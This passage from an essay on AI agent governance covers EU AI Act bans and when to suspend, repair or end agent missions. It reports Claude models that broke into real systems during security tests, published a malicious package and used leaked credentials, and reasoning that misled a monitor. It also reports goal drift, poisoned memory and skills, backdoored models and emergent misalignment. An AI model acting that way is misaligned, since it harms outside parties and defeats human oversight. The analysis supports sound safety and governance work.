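A website in the EU runs an agent that takes a customer's photograph of a clothed woman, sends it to an image model with instructions to undress her, and delivers the result. She has not agreed to this. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that the EU added its ban on such systems after worldwide outrage over non-consensual nudes that people made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot.

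If the website removes the nude images, the agent can still receive photographs and send files, but nobody approved it to do only that, so the mission ends. If the website continues, it is breaking the ban. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The operator might propose to restrict the service to adults who consent to images of themselves. The ban would allow that only if consent is freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. The explanatory recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) add that a system intended for such images should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. A tick box saying "I have permission" that nobody verifies would be weak evidence of consent. The restricted service would also differ from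 the one the approver accepted, so it needs its own application.

The answer changes if a clothing retailer runs an agent that shows customers how a coat would look on them, and one customer gets it to produce a nude picture of a colleague. The retailer's goal is lawful, and the ban on use covers deployers only when they use a system to make the forbidden material. The provider, however, breaks the ban if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the recitals, these could include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or others report. If the retailer built the agent itself, it is probably both deployer and provider.

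It is still uncertain how much protection is adequate. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reported that the Commission was consulting until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines for the ban.

### An agent that reads employees' emotions

A call centre in Dublin has an agent that coaches its staff. It listens to their calls, infers from their voices when they are angry or bored, and sends their supervisors a weekly score with advice. Coaching staff is lawful, but Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits using AI to infer employees' emotions from biometric data such as the voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The exception doesn't apply here because the agent is meant to make calls more polite.

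Without the emotion scores, the agent could still use written transcripts to check whether the employee confirmed the caller's identity, explained the refund correctly and answered the question. An approver who wanted better service would probably have approved this, so the call centre can apply for a narrower mission. It should also remove the agent's access to the recordings, because otherwise the agent could keep inferring anger from voices and report it as low "energy". If the approver had wanted the agent only to identify bad-tempered staff, the call centre would have no narrower mission to apply for.

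The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 make a narrow exception for emotion recognition used only for an employee's own training. The results must not reach human resources staff or affect the employee's assessment or promotion. This agent does not qualify for the exception because it sends its scores to supervisors.

If the agent analysed only the callers' voices, the workplace ban would not apply. The call centre would need to separate the two sides of each recording so that the agent never received the employee's voice. Emotion recognition is still on the high-risk list, so the postponed duties would apply from December 2027. Data protection law already applies. The transcript version may also be high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance.

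### Missions that become unlawful later

Suppose the website had approved its nude-image mission in January 2026, with an end date of 31 January 2027, and that the mission broke no other law. It became unlawful under the AI Act on 2 December, though nobody had changed the agent. The operator had several warnings:

- In March, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records, members of the Parliament proposed the ban.
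- On 7 May the Parliament and the member states reached agreement, which the Commission announced in European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026).
- On 24 July the regulation appeared in the Official Journal, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), and it entered into force three days later.

The operator had just over four months from publication to wind the mission down. A change in the law is another event the authorization server cannot detect, so someone has to watch for it. The operator can note in each mission's file the countries, kinds of data and groups of people it involves, and name a person to compare new laws with those notes. That person should also follow guidelines and court rulings, which can change what a law means in practice. The Commission has to keep Article 5 under review,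 so the list may grow again.

Once a ban has a start date, the company can schedule the revocation for the day before, or replace the mission with one that expires that day. Expiry would cut off the agent's tokens on time even if everyone forgot about the ban.

Article 5 applies even to systems already on the market. The high-risk duties, by contrast, will apply to an older system only if its design changes significantly after they start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

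An operator can also end a mission too early. The high-risk duties for Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days before that date, the EU postponed them by 16 months. A company that had permanently ended a lawful mission in June because it couldn't meet these duties would have lost it unnecessarily. It would have done better to schedule the ending for 1 August and cancel it when the delay became law.

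A mission can also become forbidden under an unchanged law if the mission itself changes. The call centre might start with an agent that analyses only callers and later use it on staff, or a US company might extend its coaching agent to an office in Ireland. Bowman raised a similar worry that one DHS office could reuse a model that another had reviewed for a different mission. Under Vought's memorandum, a significant change in an AI system's context, scope or intended purpose is a "significant modification", and private operators could use that definition to decide when to check the law again.

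## Ending a mission because its purpose is corrupted beyond repair

A mission with a sound mandate and a lawful task can still fail if the agent stops doing the task. An agent's purpose is corrupted when the agent reliably pursues something other than what the approver approved. Suppose the invoice agent is meant to clear a list of mismatches by correcting the accounts, but starts posting whatever entries empty the list, whether or not the invoices agree with the ledger. Its stated goal is still "reconcile Q3 invoices" and its tokens are valid, but it now hides the discrepancies the company wanted it to resolve.

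This can happen without the agent intending it. OpenAI describes a similar failure called reward-seeking, in which a model learns to pursue what its grader rewards instead of what its designers intended. A simpler example is an image classifier that learns to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. Such a system looks correct as long as the substitute and the real goal give the same results.

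### Telling corruption from other failures

The word "reliably" excludes a single error. If the agent once posts a $400 correction to the wrong supplier, the company reverses the entry and carries on. If the agent splits a $900 correction in two to get under the $500 limit, it is pursuing the right goal by bad means, and the accounting system should start checking totals. The setup may also be at fault. If an engineer has connected the agent to last year's ledger, it will post sensible corrections to the wrong accounts until somebody fixes the connection.

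To tell these apart, the company can run a fresh copy of the agent on the same invoices in a copy of the accounting system, then correct one suspected cause at a time and see whether the behaviour returns.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Real cases can combine several faults. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a secret in a fictional company's systems. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

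In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. It changed its view after replaying the transcripts. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of output in isolation, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and it calls the models' willingness to risk harm to finish the task recklessness.

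Both faults were in how the models pursued their assigned task. Anthropic found no goals beyond that task and no attempt to hide what the models had done. Two of the models also responded well to correction. Claude Opus 4.7 acted against a real company's website in about 69% of unaltered replays, but in none of the replays where a note from the operator prohibited access. When its instructions offered a way to end a broken exercise, an internal research model gave up within four turns of losing its target in every replay.

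Mythos 5 is harder to classify. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped it in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Since limits are part of a mission, one could argue that a model that keeps overriding them is pursuing a different task, namely finding the secret by any means. But the original prompts did not list which systems were in scope, and the replays began from a transcript already full of harmful steps, which may have encouraged more. It is therefore fairer to conclude that Mythos 5 pursued its assigned task by bad means in a faulty set-up.

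That finding would not have justified fixing the network and resuming with the same model. In simulated exercises that Anthropic built afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, but the gap between the models still suggests that much of the fault lay in Mythos 5 itself.

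Anyone judging an agent's purpose should look at its actions before its explanations. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, which claimed that everything was simulated. The monitor flagged about half when Anthropic removed that reasoning.

### A test for "beyond repair"

A company can repair an agent with a corrupted purpose only if it has all of the following:

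1. a known clean state, meaning a version of the affected part that predates the corruption or that somebody has independently checked;
2. a complete record of what the agent derived from the corrupted part, including summaries, rules, messages and actions;
3. follow-up tests that the restored agent passes, including tests that recreate the conditions in which it went wrong.

If any of these is unobtainable, the company should terminate the mission. No law or standard prescribes this test, which combines requirements from separate lines of research.

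The test is strict because repair is harder to prove than damage. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that one successful path is enough to establish an attack, but a recovery has to cover every place where the same influence could act again. They found that evidence on repairing derived material "remains sparse".

Even a company with good logs can find it hard to complete the record. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. It found that incident in August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigator, and then widened the search to about 481 million.

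What the company needs depends on where the corruption sits:

| Where it sits | Clean state | Derived material to trace |
|---|---|---|
| Written goal | The text in the mission record | Everything the agent did under the altered text |
| Stored memory | A backup from before the bad entry | Summaries, profiles and rules built on it |
| Tools and workflow rules | The last reviewed version | Procedures the agent wrote for itself |
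| Model's weights | An earlier version, or another model | Other models that somebody trained on its output |
| Sub-agents | New copies with reviewed instructions | Messages and files they passed on |
| People giving instructions | Someone else with the right to give them | Every instruction the person gave |

The survey cites a study in which poisoned shared memory looked like a fault in the model. An operator who misdiagnosed the problem this way might retrain the model and leave the poisoned memory in place.

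### The written goal and drift from it

The goal is usually the easiest part to restore, since the company can check it against the fingerprint in the mission record. If the approved text was bad, for example "empty the mismatch list", the agent may be doing what it was told. The company then needs a new approval.

An agent can also move away from a goal that nobody has changed, which researchers call goal drift. *Technical Report* (2025) found it in every agent tested, especially over long tasks and under pressure to do something else. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Each agent was told to maximise profit from a simulated stock portfolio, while news and messages from stakeholders pushed it to cut emissions. If an agent has invested all its money, its drift score is the fraction held in the wrong stocks, from 0 to 1.

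Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at about zero drift. The team then took a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had other models continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had kept to the goal when starting fresh, but here they generally increased the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across all the share-trading tests.

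In a second experiment, the team had a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote that same model's system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. A company that corrects an agent's instructions should therefore start a fresh conversation instead of continuing the old one.

The company also has to deal with what the agent has already done. In another of the tests, several models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones. A repaired invoice agent could likewise post correct new entries but leave the false ones in the ledger.

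The simulations had ten runs each and used models from 2024 and 2025. The effect of an inherited history varied when the team tried a simulated emergency room. The results are a good reason to test for inherited drift, but they don't show how often it occurs in current models.

An agent can also drift toward a goal that sounds admirable. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents increasingly broke their instructions when pressured with appeals to a safety-related value such as privacy or security. If a company prefers the more cautious result, it should approve that as a new mission rather than learn of the change from the logs.

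### Stored memory

An agent with long-term memory can carry a bad instruction into tasks unrelated to its source. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the invoice agent. A supplier's document contains a payment procedure that is valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the procedure without the date, and on 13 July it sends a payment to an obsolete account.

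The team tested 310 such cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. In each case, the team exposed the agent to a harmful instruction during an ordinary task, then gave it a later task that might trigger the instruction. Separately, they had the agent repair its memory. On average, the instruction persisted in 84.2% of cases and caused the harmful result in 50.3%.

Repair was less reliable than the deletion rate alone would suggest. Agents removed or neutralised the bad memory in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but kept all the good memories they needed in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. Results also varied greatly between set-ups. With GPT-5.5 and a memory system called A-MEM, repair succeeded in 93% of cases in one agent framework and 24% in another. The team ran each case only once per set-up, so small differences mean little, but a gap that large means a company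 has to test its own set-up.

The agents in this experiment had to work out for themselves which memory was bad, and repair is much easier when somebody already knows. In *MemPoison* (2026), deleting the known bad entry and running the task again returned more than 90% of the poisoned responses to normal. Li, Guo and Yu automated the search in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), using a method that looks for memories that react abnormally to small disturbances and suppresses them. It cut the success of one class of attacks by more than 95% while preserving most of the agents' usefulness.

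Bad content in an agent's memory cannot always be separated from good content automatically. *memorywire* (2026) planted 30 bad entries in a memory store and compared ways to recover. Knowing where each entry came from helped most. On a scale where doing nothing scores zero and a perfect recovery scores one, a filter that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. No automatic method that spared the rest of the store could remove an instruction embedded in a true statement. Suppose the invoice agent remembers, in a single entry, that a supplier has moved to Leeds and that its invoices no longer need checking. Deleting the entry would also delete the new address, so a person has to separate the address from the instruction.

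The bad entry may also have produced others. *MemTX* (2026) proposes a repair that follows every recorded link from the bad entry. The system withdraws beliefs that depended on the entry, sets aside summaries for rebuilding, and reverses actions where it can. If the agent has already issued an irreversible refund, the system can only log it. It also cannot find a link that nobody recorded. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) similarly concludes that recovery needs records connecting evidence, tools, memory, changes and actions. A company that kept no such records can still erase the whole memory, but it cannot show that it has found everything the memory affected.

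### Workflow rules, sub-agents and people

Some agents turn their experience into skills, which are saved procedures they can reuse. Deleting the original experience may leave the skill behind. In the *SkillJack* (2026) experiments, 80% of implanted behaviours survived deletion of the records behind them. Inspecting the skills did not help much either, because an AI judge flagged only 11.4% of them, compared with 98.5% of the original records. If the corrupted experience may have shaped several skills, the company should restore the last reviewed set of skills.

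Agents can also copy a bad skill into new ones. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes an experiment in which researchers removed eight planted skills and let the agents keep working. Five rounds later, agents using the Qwen3 model were still writing the bad pattern into new skills in 68% of tasks, while agents using two other models returned to normal immediately. A test on the day of the repair would miss a pattern that returns only with further use.

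Sub-agents spread corruption through ordinary messages. In the survey's example, a planning agent tells another agent, "the customer may prefer email; verify before sending". If the message becomes "send email to the customer", the advice has become an order. Correcting the planning agent doesn't correct the agent that received the message. A delegation graph like the one in *VERA* shows who authorised whom, but here the company also needs to know who sent what to whom.

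Sometimes the corruption comes from a person. If a finance clerk tells the invoice agent to skip a friend's invoices, the company can remove the clerk's access, review the instructions the clerk gave and restore the checks. It should also check the agent's memory. In one *MemSecBench* case, an attacker planted a rule about sharing a homeowner's data during an ordinary conversation, and the agent followed it later when the homeowner asked for something else.

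If the approver is the source of the corruption, someone else has to judge the repair. If the company itself now wants the agent to favour certain suppliers, the agent's principal has changed its purpose, so the agent isn't corrupted. The new purpose, if lawful, needs its own approval.

### The model's weights

Nobody can delete a purpose from a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, like a line from a file. The usual remedy is further training. Doubts about it go back to a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises. The researchers deliberately trained models to write safe or vulnerable code depending on the year given in the prompt. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and in some settings made it harder to find. The study did not show that models develop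 such behaviour on their own.

More recent work concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no bad answers to the standard test questions, but the rate was ten times higher, at 0.41%, when the team asked for answers in a format that resembled the insecure code. The original GPT-4o gave none.

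That is a low rate, and the extra training helped. Mixing good and bad examples from the start hid much more of the bad behavior. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions but 22.3% of the time in the code-like format. A company that tests a repaired model only with ordinary questions could miss this, and a model may also behave better when it detects a test.

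*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers some help in choosing better questions. It studies a different remedy, in which developers add a prompt during training that asks for the bad behaviour. Later prompts brought the behaviour back most strongly when they produced internal activity most like that of the original training prompt. Testers with access to a model's internals could use this similarity to look for risky prompts before release.

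Other experiments had better results. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) paired 12 kinds of harmful training with 12 kinds of corrective training in each of three models, and found little misalignment left in most combinations. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, working as an automated researcher, had found training methods that reduced ten alignment failures, including deception and privacy violations. The methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score and also worked on tests that Claude had not seen. Anthropic did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

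There is reason to check that a repair has worked. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed at first to repair a model almost at once, but the researchers later traced most of that effect to differences in the length of the training answers. After correcting for length, they could move models back and forth between bad and good behaviour repeatedly.

Returning to an earlier version, when one exists, is a more reliable repair. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping training earlier avoided the problem and kept more than 90% of the performance on the intended task. Anthropic tried something similar in its incident investigation. It returned to a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued training with more exercises that teach appropriate boundaries, such as accepting that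 a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, biased reasoning averaged about 2.8 in the new version, 4.1 in the released model and 5.2 in the half-trained version from which both were trained. The added exercises helped considerably, but Anthropic never found a single root cause.

Most companies that run agents can't do any of this themselves, because the provider holds the earlier versions. They can change models, or ask the provider when the behaviour began and which version predates it. If the provider doesn't know, that model has no known clean state.

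### Rebuilding from clean parts

Critics of permanent termination can fairly say that most of this can be repaired. The company could discard the agent's memory, skills and conversation, choose another model, restore the approved goal and start again. Nothing inside the old agent would carry over, so it would hardly matter which parts had been derived from which. The results on deleting known entries and returning to earlier model versions support this view, and a rebuild is often the best repair.

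Rebuilding an agent doesn't remove what the old one wrote elsewhere. The invoice agent's false entries remain in the ledger, and a new agent that learns the company's habits from the ledger may repeat them. Emails, shared documents and other agents' memories can pass on errors in the same way. The company also has to know that the parts it uses for the rebuild are uncorrupted, which is difficult if nobody has found the cause. If the fault was in the model and the company replaces only the memory, the new agent will have the same fault.

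Whether the rebuilt agent has the same mission depends on what the company replaced and why. Replacing one part does not end the mission, and neither does a routine model change. If investigators trace the false entries to one bad memory, restore a backup and correct the ledger, and the agent then passes its tests, the approver can let the original mission resume.

If the company replaces every part of the agent because it cannot find the cause of the corruption, it has built a new agent with the same instructions rather than repaired the old one. The evidence that persuaded the approver to trust the first agent concerned parts that no longer exist. Under McGuinness's draft, a replacement with a new identity also could not use the old record, because that record names the original agent. The company should terminate the old mission and propose the rebuilt agent for a successor mission, even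 if the wording of the task stays the same.

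## Choosing between narrowing, suspending and terminating

When a company finds its invoice agent posting false entries, it has to act before it knows whether the cause is a bad memory, a faulty model or a dishonest clerk. No law or standard prescribes an order for the decision, but this one avoids the worst mistakes:

1. Stop further harm.
2. Ask whether the mandate has gone or the purpose is forbidden. If so, terminate the mission.
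3. If the purpose is corrupted, ask whether anyone can repair it. If not, terminate the mission.
4. Otherwise, compare the risk of resuming the mission with the cost of ending it.

The company can take the first step before anyone knows the cause. If the harm clearly comes from one permission, the company can narrow the mission. For example, it could have the accounting system refuse the agent's journal entries while the agent continues to read invoices and propose corrections. If nobody knows which permission is doing the harm, the company should suspend the whole mission. If an attacker may be involved, it should quarantine the mission to preserve the records.

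### Why costs don't count at the second step

If the mandate has ended, the people weighing the mission's benefits against its harms have no right to resume it, even if the benefits appear greater. If a law forbids the purpose, the legislature has already weighed the benefits of such work against its harms. A company that repeated this assessment for itself would sometimes decide to break the law because the profit would exceed the fine.

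A large penalty in the calculation wouldn't solve this, because a mission with a large enough benefit could still outweigh it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law governs the power to halt machines, reports that Benavoli and colleagues proved a similar point about shutdown commands. To make disobedience always wrong, its penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. The designer therefore has to give the command "lexical priority", which means ranking it above every other goal so that no reward can outweigh it.

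If the facts behind either ground are in doubt, the mission should stay suspended while someone checks them.

A mission that fails the repair test also ends without a comparison of downsides, in this case because nobody can usefully estimate the risk of resuming without a clean version to restore or a full record of the damage.

### A rule for the remaining cases

Let p be the chance that the mission, once repaired and resumed, causes the harm that worries the company. Let H be the size of that harm and V the extra cost of termination over suspension. Resuming the mission carries an expected loss of p × H, while ending it costs V for certain. The company should therefore terminate the mission when

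p × H > V, which is the same as p > V / H.

Suppose the false entries came from one bad memory, and the company has restored a backup and corrected the ledger. Ending the mission would cost an extra $40,000, for validating a successor and paying bookkeepers in the meantime. Another run of false entries would cost $2 million, mostly for restating the company's accounts. The company should therefore end the mission if p, the probability of another run after resuming, is above $40,000 / $2,000,000, or 2%. The expected loss from resuming is $20,000 if p is 1%, so the company should resume the mission, but $100,000 if p is 5%, so the company should end it.

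V should leave out anything the company pays either way, such as for the investigation. The company should estimate H as carefully as p. If another run of false entries would cost only $200,000, the threshold rises to 20%.

### When nobody knows the risk

Suppose the engineers think there is an 80% chance that they fixed the fault, in which case p is 0.5%, and a 20% chance that they missed something, in which case p is 10%. The more likely figure is well below the threshold, but the average, 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.4%, is above it. A company that had to decide today should therefore terminate the mission.

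The decision to terminate can usually wait, because a suspended mission can still be resumed or terminated later. Suppose a test would show for certain whether the repair had worked. There is an 80% chance that the company would then resume the mission, with an expected loss of $10,000, and a 20% chance that it would terminate the mission, at a cost of $40,000. The average is $16,000, compared with $40,000 for terminating now. Testing first is therefore better than terminating now if the test and the suspension together cost less than $24,000.

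Real tests are less decisive. If the repaired agent completes 20 trial missions without a serious error, its risk of one per mission could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Bringing that upper limit below 2% would take 149 clean trials, each resembling the full mission. A company will rarely run that many, so it needs other evidence, above all confirmation of what caused the failure and that the repair removed it. It should also set a date on which the mission ends if the evidence is still too weak, because otherwise a suspension can continue for a long time with nobody responsible for it.

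### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts only the losses included in H, and a company will naturally think of its own first. If the false entries would also cost suppliers $2 million, H is $4 million and the threshold falls to 1%. The economic model in Zhang and Xu helps explain why such losses are left out. An agent's provider gains only part of the benefit of making it safer, so it invests too little in safety when some of the harm falls on other people. Some harms, such as wrongly cutting off a disabled person's income, are also poorly measured in dollars, so a company should set separate limits on them.

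An average loss also understates the danger to a company that couldn't survive the worst case. A business with $1.5 million in reserves should be more cautious about a 1% chance of losing $2 million than the threshold suggests.

The rule can also end a mission too readily, because it ignores the chance that the replacement, such as a bookkeeper, causes the same harm. If that chance is r, the company should compare (p − r) × H with V. With p at 3% and r at 1.5%, (p − r) × H is $30,000, which is less than V, so the company should resume a mission that the simpler rule would have ended.

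### Fixed triggers

Some developers would rather settle all this in advance. *TERMINATE.md* (2026) is a proposed format for a text file that sits with an agent's code and lists the events that shut it down "permanently". Its publishers call it an open standard, though they are also offering its web domain for sale. By default, any of these events starts the shutdown at once, and the agent abandons unfinished work:

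- a confirmed security breach
- a detected attempt to take data out
- a severe policy violation
- a legal hold, such as a court order
- an instruction from an authorised person
- three emergency stops within 24 hours
- a single session that costs more than $1,000

Fixed triggers work when nobody is watching, and a manager with a deadline can't argue for an exception. Counting emergency stops also makes some sense, because if a fault keeps returning after each restart, probably nobody has found its cause. The *TERMINATE.md* specification treats three emergency stops in a day as a sign of systemic instability.

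But a count can't distinguish three failures by the agent from three false alarms by one faulty monitor. It can also miss a persistent fault. An agent that fails every 13 hours never has three emergency stops within 24 hours, so it could keep failing for months.

The cost limit is harder to defend because a large bill is weak evidence that a mission has lost its mandate or purpose. In the invoice example, ending the mission over a $1,000 bill would cost forty times as much as the bill, and a spending cap that suspended the agent would protect the money just as well. A legal hold generally requires a company to preserve evidence, which calls for quarantine rather than a permanent end. Developers can change all the defaults, and most developers should do so.

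The shutdown is also less permanent than its name suggests, because the same agent can start again once a person completes a restart checklist and deletes a lock file. That is closer to quarantine than to termination, and most of the defaults are reasonable triggers for quarantine. However, the file that sets these defaults is not a reliable guide to the law. It cites Article 5 of the EU AI Act as a source of withdrawal procedures for high-risk systems, but Article 5 lists prohibited practices.

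A company can sensibly let fixed triggers suspend a mission but have a person decide whether to terminate it, since a mistaken termination loses V, while a mistaken suspension may lose a morning's work. The exception is the mission's end date, which can terminate the mission automatically because the approver agreed to it in advance.

### Graded responses

A company can also reduce an agent's freedom in steps as its control over the agent weakens. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes this for military agents under the name Agentic Military AI Governance Framework (AMAGF). Its central measure is the Control Quality Score, which combines six measurements, each from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control):

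- how closely the agent's reading of its orders matches what the operator meant
- how far corrections change its behaviour
- how closely its beliefs match the operator's
- how much of its allowance for irreversible actions remains
- how recently the agent and the operator compared notes
- what share of a group of agents still responds properly

The overall score is the lowest of the six, and it determines the response:

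| Control Quality Score | Response |
|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Continue with routine monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Check the agent more often |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Allow only reversible actions |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Allow only self-preservation and holding position; a person authorises each action |
| Below 0.2 | Go to a predefined safe state, such as returning to base |

Sahoo illustrates the score with an imaginary mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. The score starts at 0.92. After 23 minutes an enemy feeds the drones false sensor data, three of them accept it, and the score drops to 0.64. The commander orders all eight to ignore the false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, the score falls to 0.58, and the system restricts all eight to reversible actions. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs about the target and rebuilds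 them from trusted sources. By minute 45 the score is back to 0.86, and the mission has continued throughout.

Using the lowest of the six measurements prevents five good ones from hiding a bad one. Their average at the worst moment was 0.78, which would have led only to more frequent checks. But the example also shows a weakness, because only the gap in beliefs fell below 0.6. The drone's failure to follow a direct order scored 0.67, which would not have restricted anything on its own, although many commanders would find it more alarming than the gap in beliefs. Sahoo acknowledges that the measurements still need calibrating against real agents.

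The company could easily adapt the allowance for irreversible actions to office work. It could score reading an invoice as 0, a journal entry as 0.01 and an email conceding money to a supplier as 0.5. The agent would have to pause for approval when its total reached 5, for example after ten such emails.

A control score can help a company decide when to narrow or suspend a mission, but it doesn't show whether the mission is legitimate. An agent that obeys every instruction could score 0.95 while working for a principal who has withdrawn the mandate. Using a score also creates a risk of what Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance" attacks, in which an enemy deliberately lowers the score to make the agents less useful. Sahoo suggests keeping the exact thresholds secret and varying them within approved limits.

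### Permission flapping

Sahoo's table uses the same cut-offs for losing permissions and regaining them. An agent whose score alternated between 0.59 and 0.61 would therefore gain or lose the right to take irreversible actions with every reading. Burak Oktenli, writing about autonomous weapons for the Modern War Institute at West Point, calls this "permission flapping". An enemy could exploit it with short bursts of jamming, using the gaps between them to influence when a weapon may fire.

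Hysteresis solves this problem by making the condition for switching back harder to meet than the condition for switching off. Engineers already use it to stop a thermostat from switching a boiler on and off every few seconds. Oktenli's version for weapons is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately". The invoice agent could lose its right to post entries as soon as its score fell below 0.6, but regain it only after the score had stayed above 0.7 for a full day and a person had agreed.

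Oktenli wants designers to specify, before a system enters service, what evidence each kind of action needs. A restored permission should also depend on the evidence used to restore it. If the company changes the agent's model after the good day but before the agent posts anything, the agent has to earn the permission again. Testers should then attack the recovery process, for example by trying to regain a permission with one brief spell of good readings.

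One objection is that an enemy who knows jamming disarms a weapon will jam it constantly. Oktenli replies that letting the weapon keep full authority when its evidence is bad would not defeat the jamming, and that designers should decide beforehand what the system may still do in poor conditions. A weapon might lose permission to fire but still navigate and track. The invoice agent could go on drafting entries for a person to post.

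Flapping also makes it riskier to base termination on a count of emergency stops. If every dip in the score triggered an emergency stop, an agent under *TERMINATE.md*'s default could shut down "permanently" within minutes because the score had moved by two hundredths.

### Who may stop a mission, and who may end it

Perez compares stopping an escalator with stopping an oil refinery. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button because the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe, but a refinery can explode if someone shuts it down badly. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

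The same division suits most agents. Any clerk who sees a false entry should be able to call for a stop, and the administrator on duty should suspend the mission first and investigate afterwards. But the system has to check who is asking. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

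An administrator should end a mission alone only when the reason is clear from the record, such as a written withdrawal of the mandate. When the decision depends on costs, the manager who would bear V shouldn't be the only person estimating p. Perez finds this weakness in many AI rules, which let a company judge for itself whether its system has become dangerous enough to stop.

*AI Agents in Action* (2026), a World Economic Forum guide for companies, distinguishes an operations owner, who supervises the agent and intervenes when it crosses a boundary, from a risk owner, who approves the agent's authority and any later expansion of it. The guide tells companies to decide in advance who settles a disagreement between the two. The mission should stay suspended until that person has decided.

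Someone also needs the power to act. Perez had two AI models independently classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80% of these, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, cases of economic harm mostly lacked someone with clear authority to order it, while cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical means. These explanations are less certain than the 80% figure, because the two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of incidents before Perez resolved their differences.

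### Notice, a chance to correct, and appeal

The people running a mission shouldn't get advance notice of an emergency suspension, but they should get the reasons soon afterwards. Zhang and Xu propose that when platforms block users' agents, emergency suspensions have a time limit and a logged technical reason. If the risk is disputed or the fault is fixable, the agent's provider should also get notice, time to correct the fault, and an appeal.

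A company can apply the same procedure to its own missions. Before ending one on grounds of cost, it should show the team its estimates of p, H and V and give them a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to repair the fault or challenge the figures. The mission stays suspended in the meantime. If the mission no longer has a mandate or its purpose is forbidden, the team has nothing to repair but can still dispute the finding. Someone who neither approved the mission nor stopped it should hear the appeal before the termination takes effect, because nobody can reverse it afterwards. When the agent belongs to another business, *Law at the Speed of AI* recommends that the contract set the notice periods and remedies in advance.

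Governments need similar limits. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Perez, the government cited a way to bypass the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic disputed the order, though it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Perez proposes that emergency orders should state their reasons, expire unless the authority shows they are still necessary, set the conditions for resuming, and be open to prompt review.

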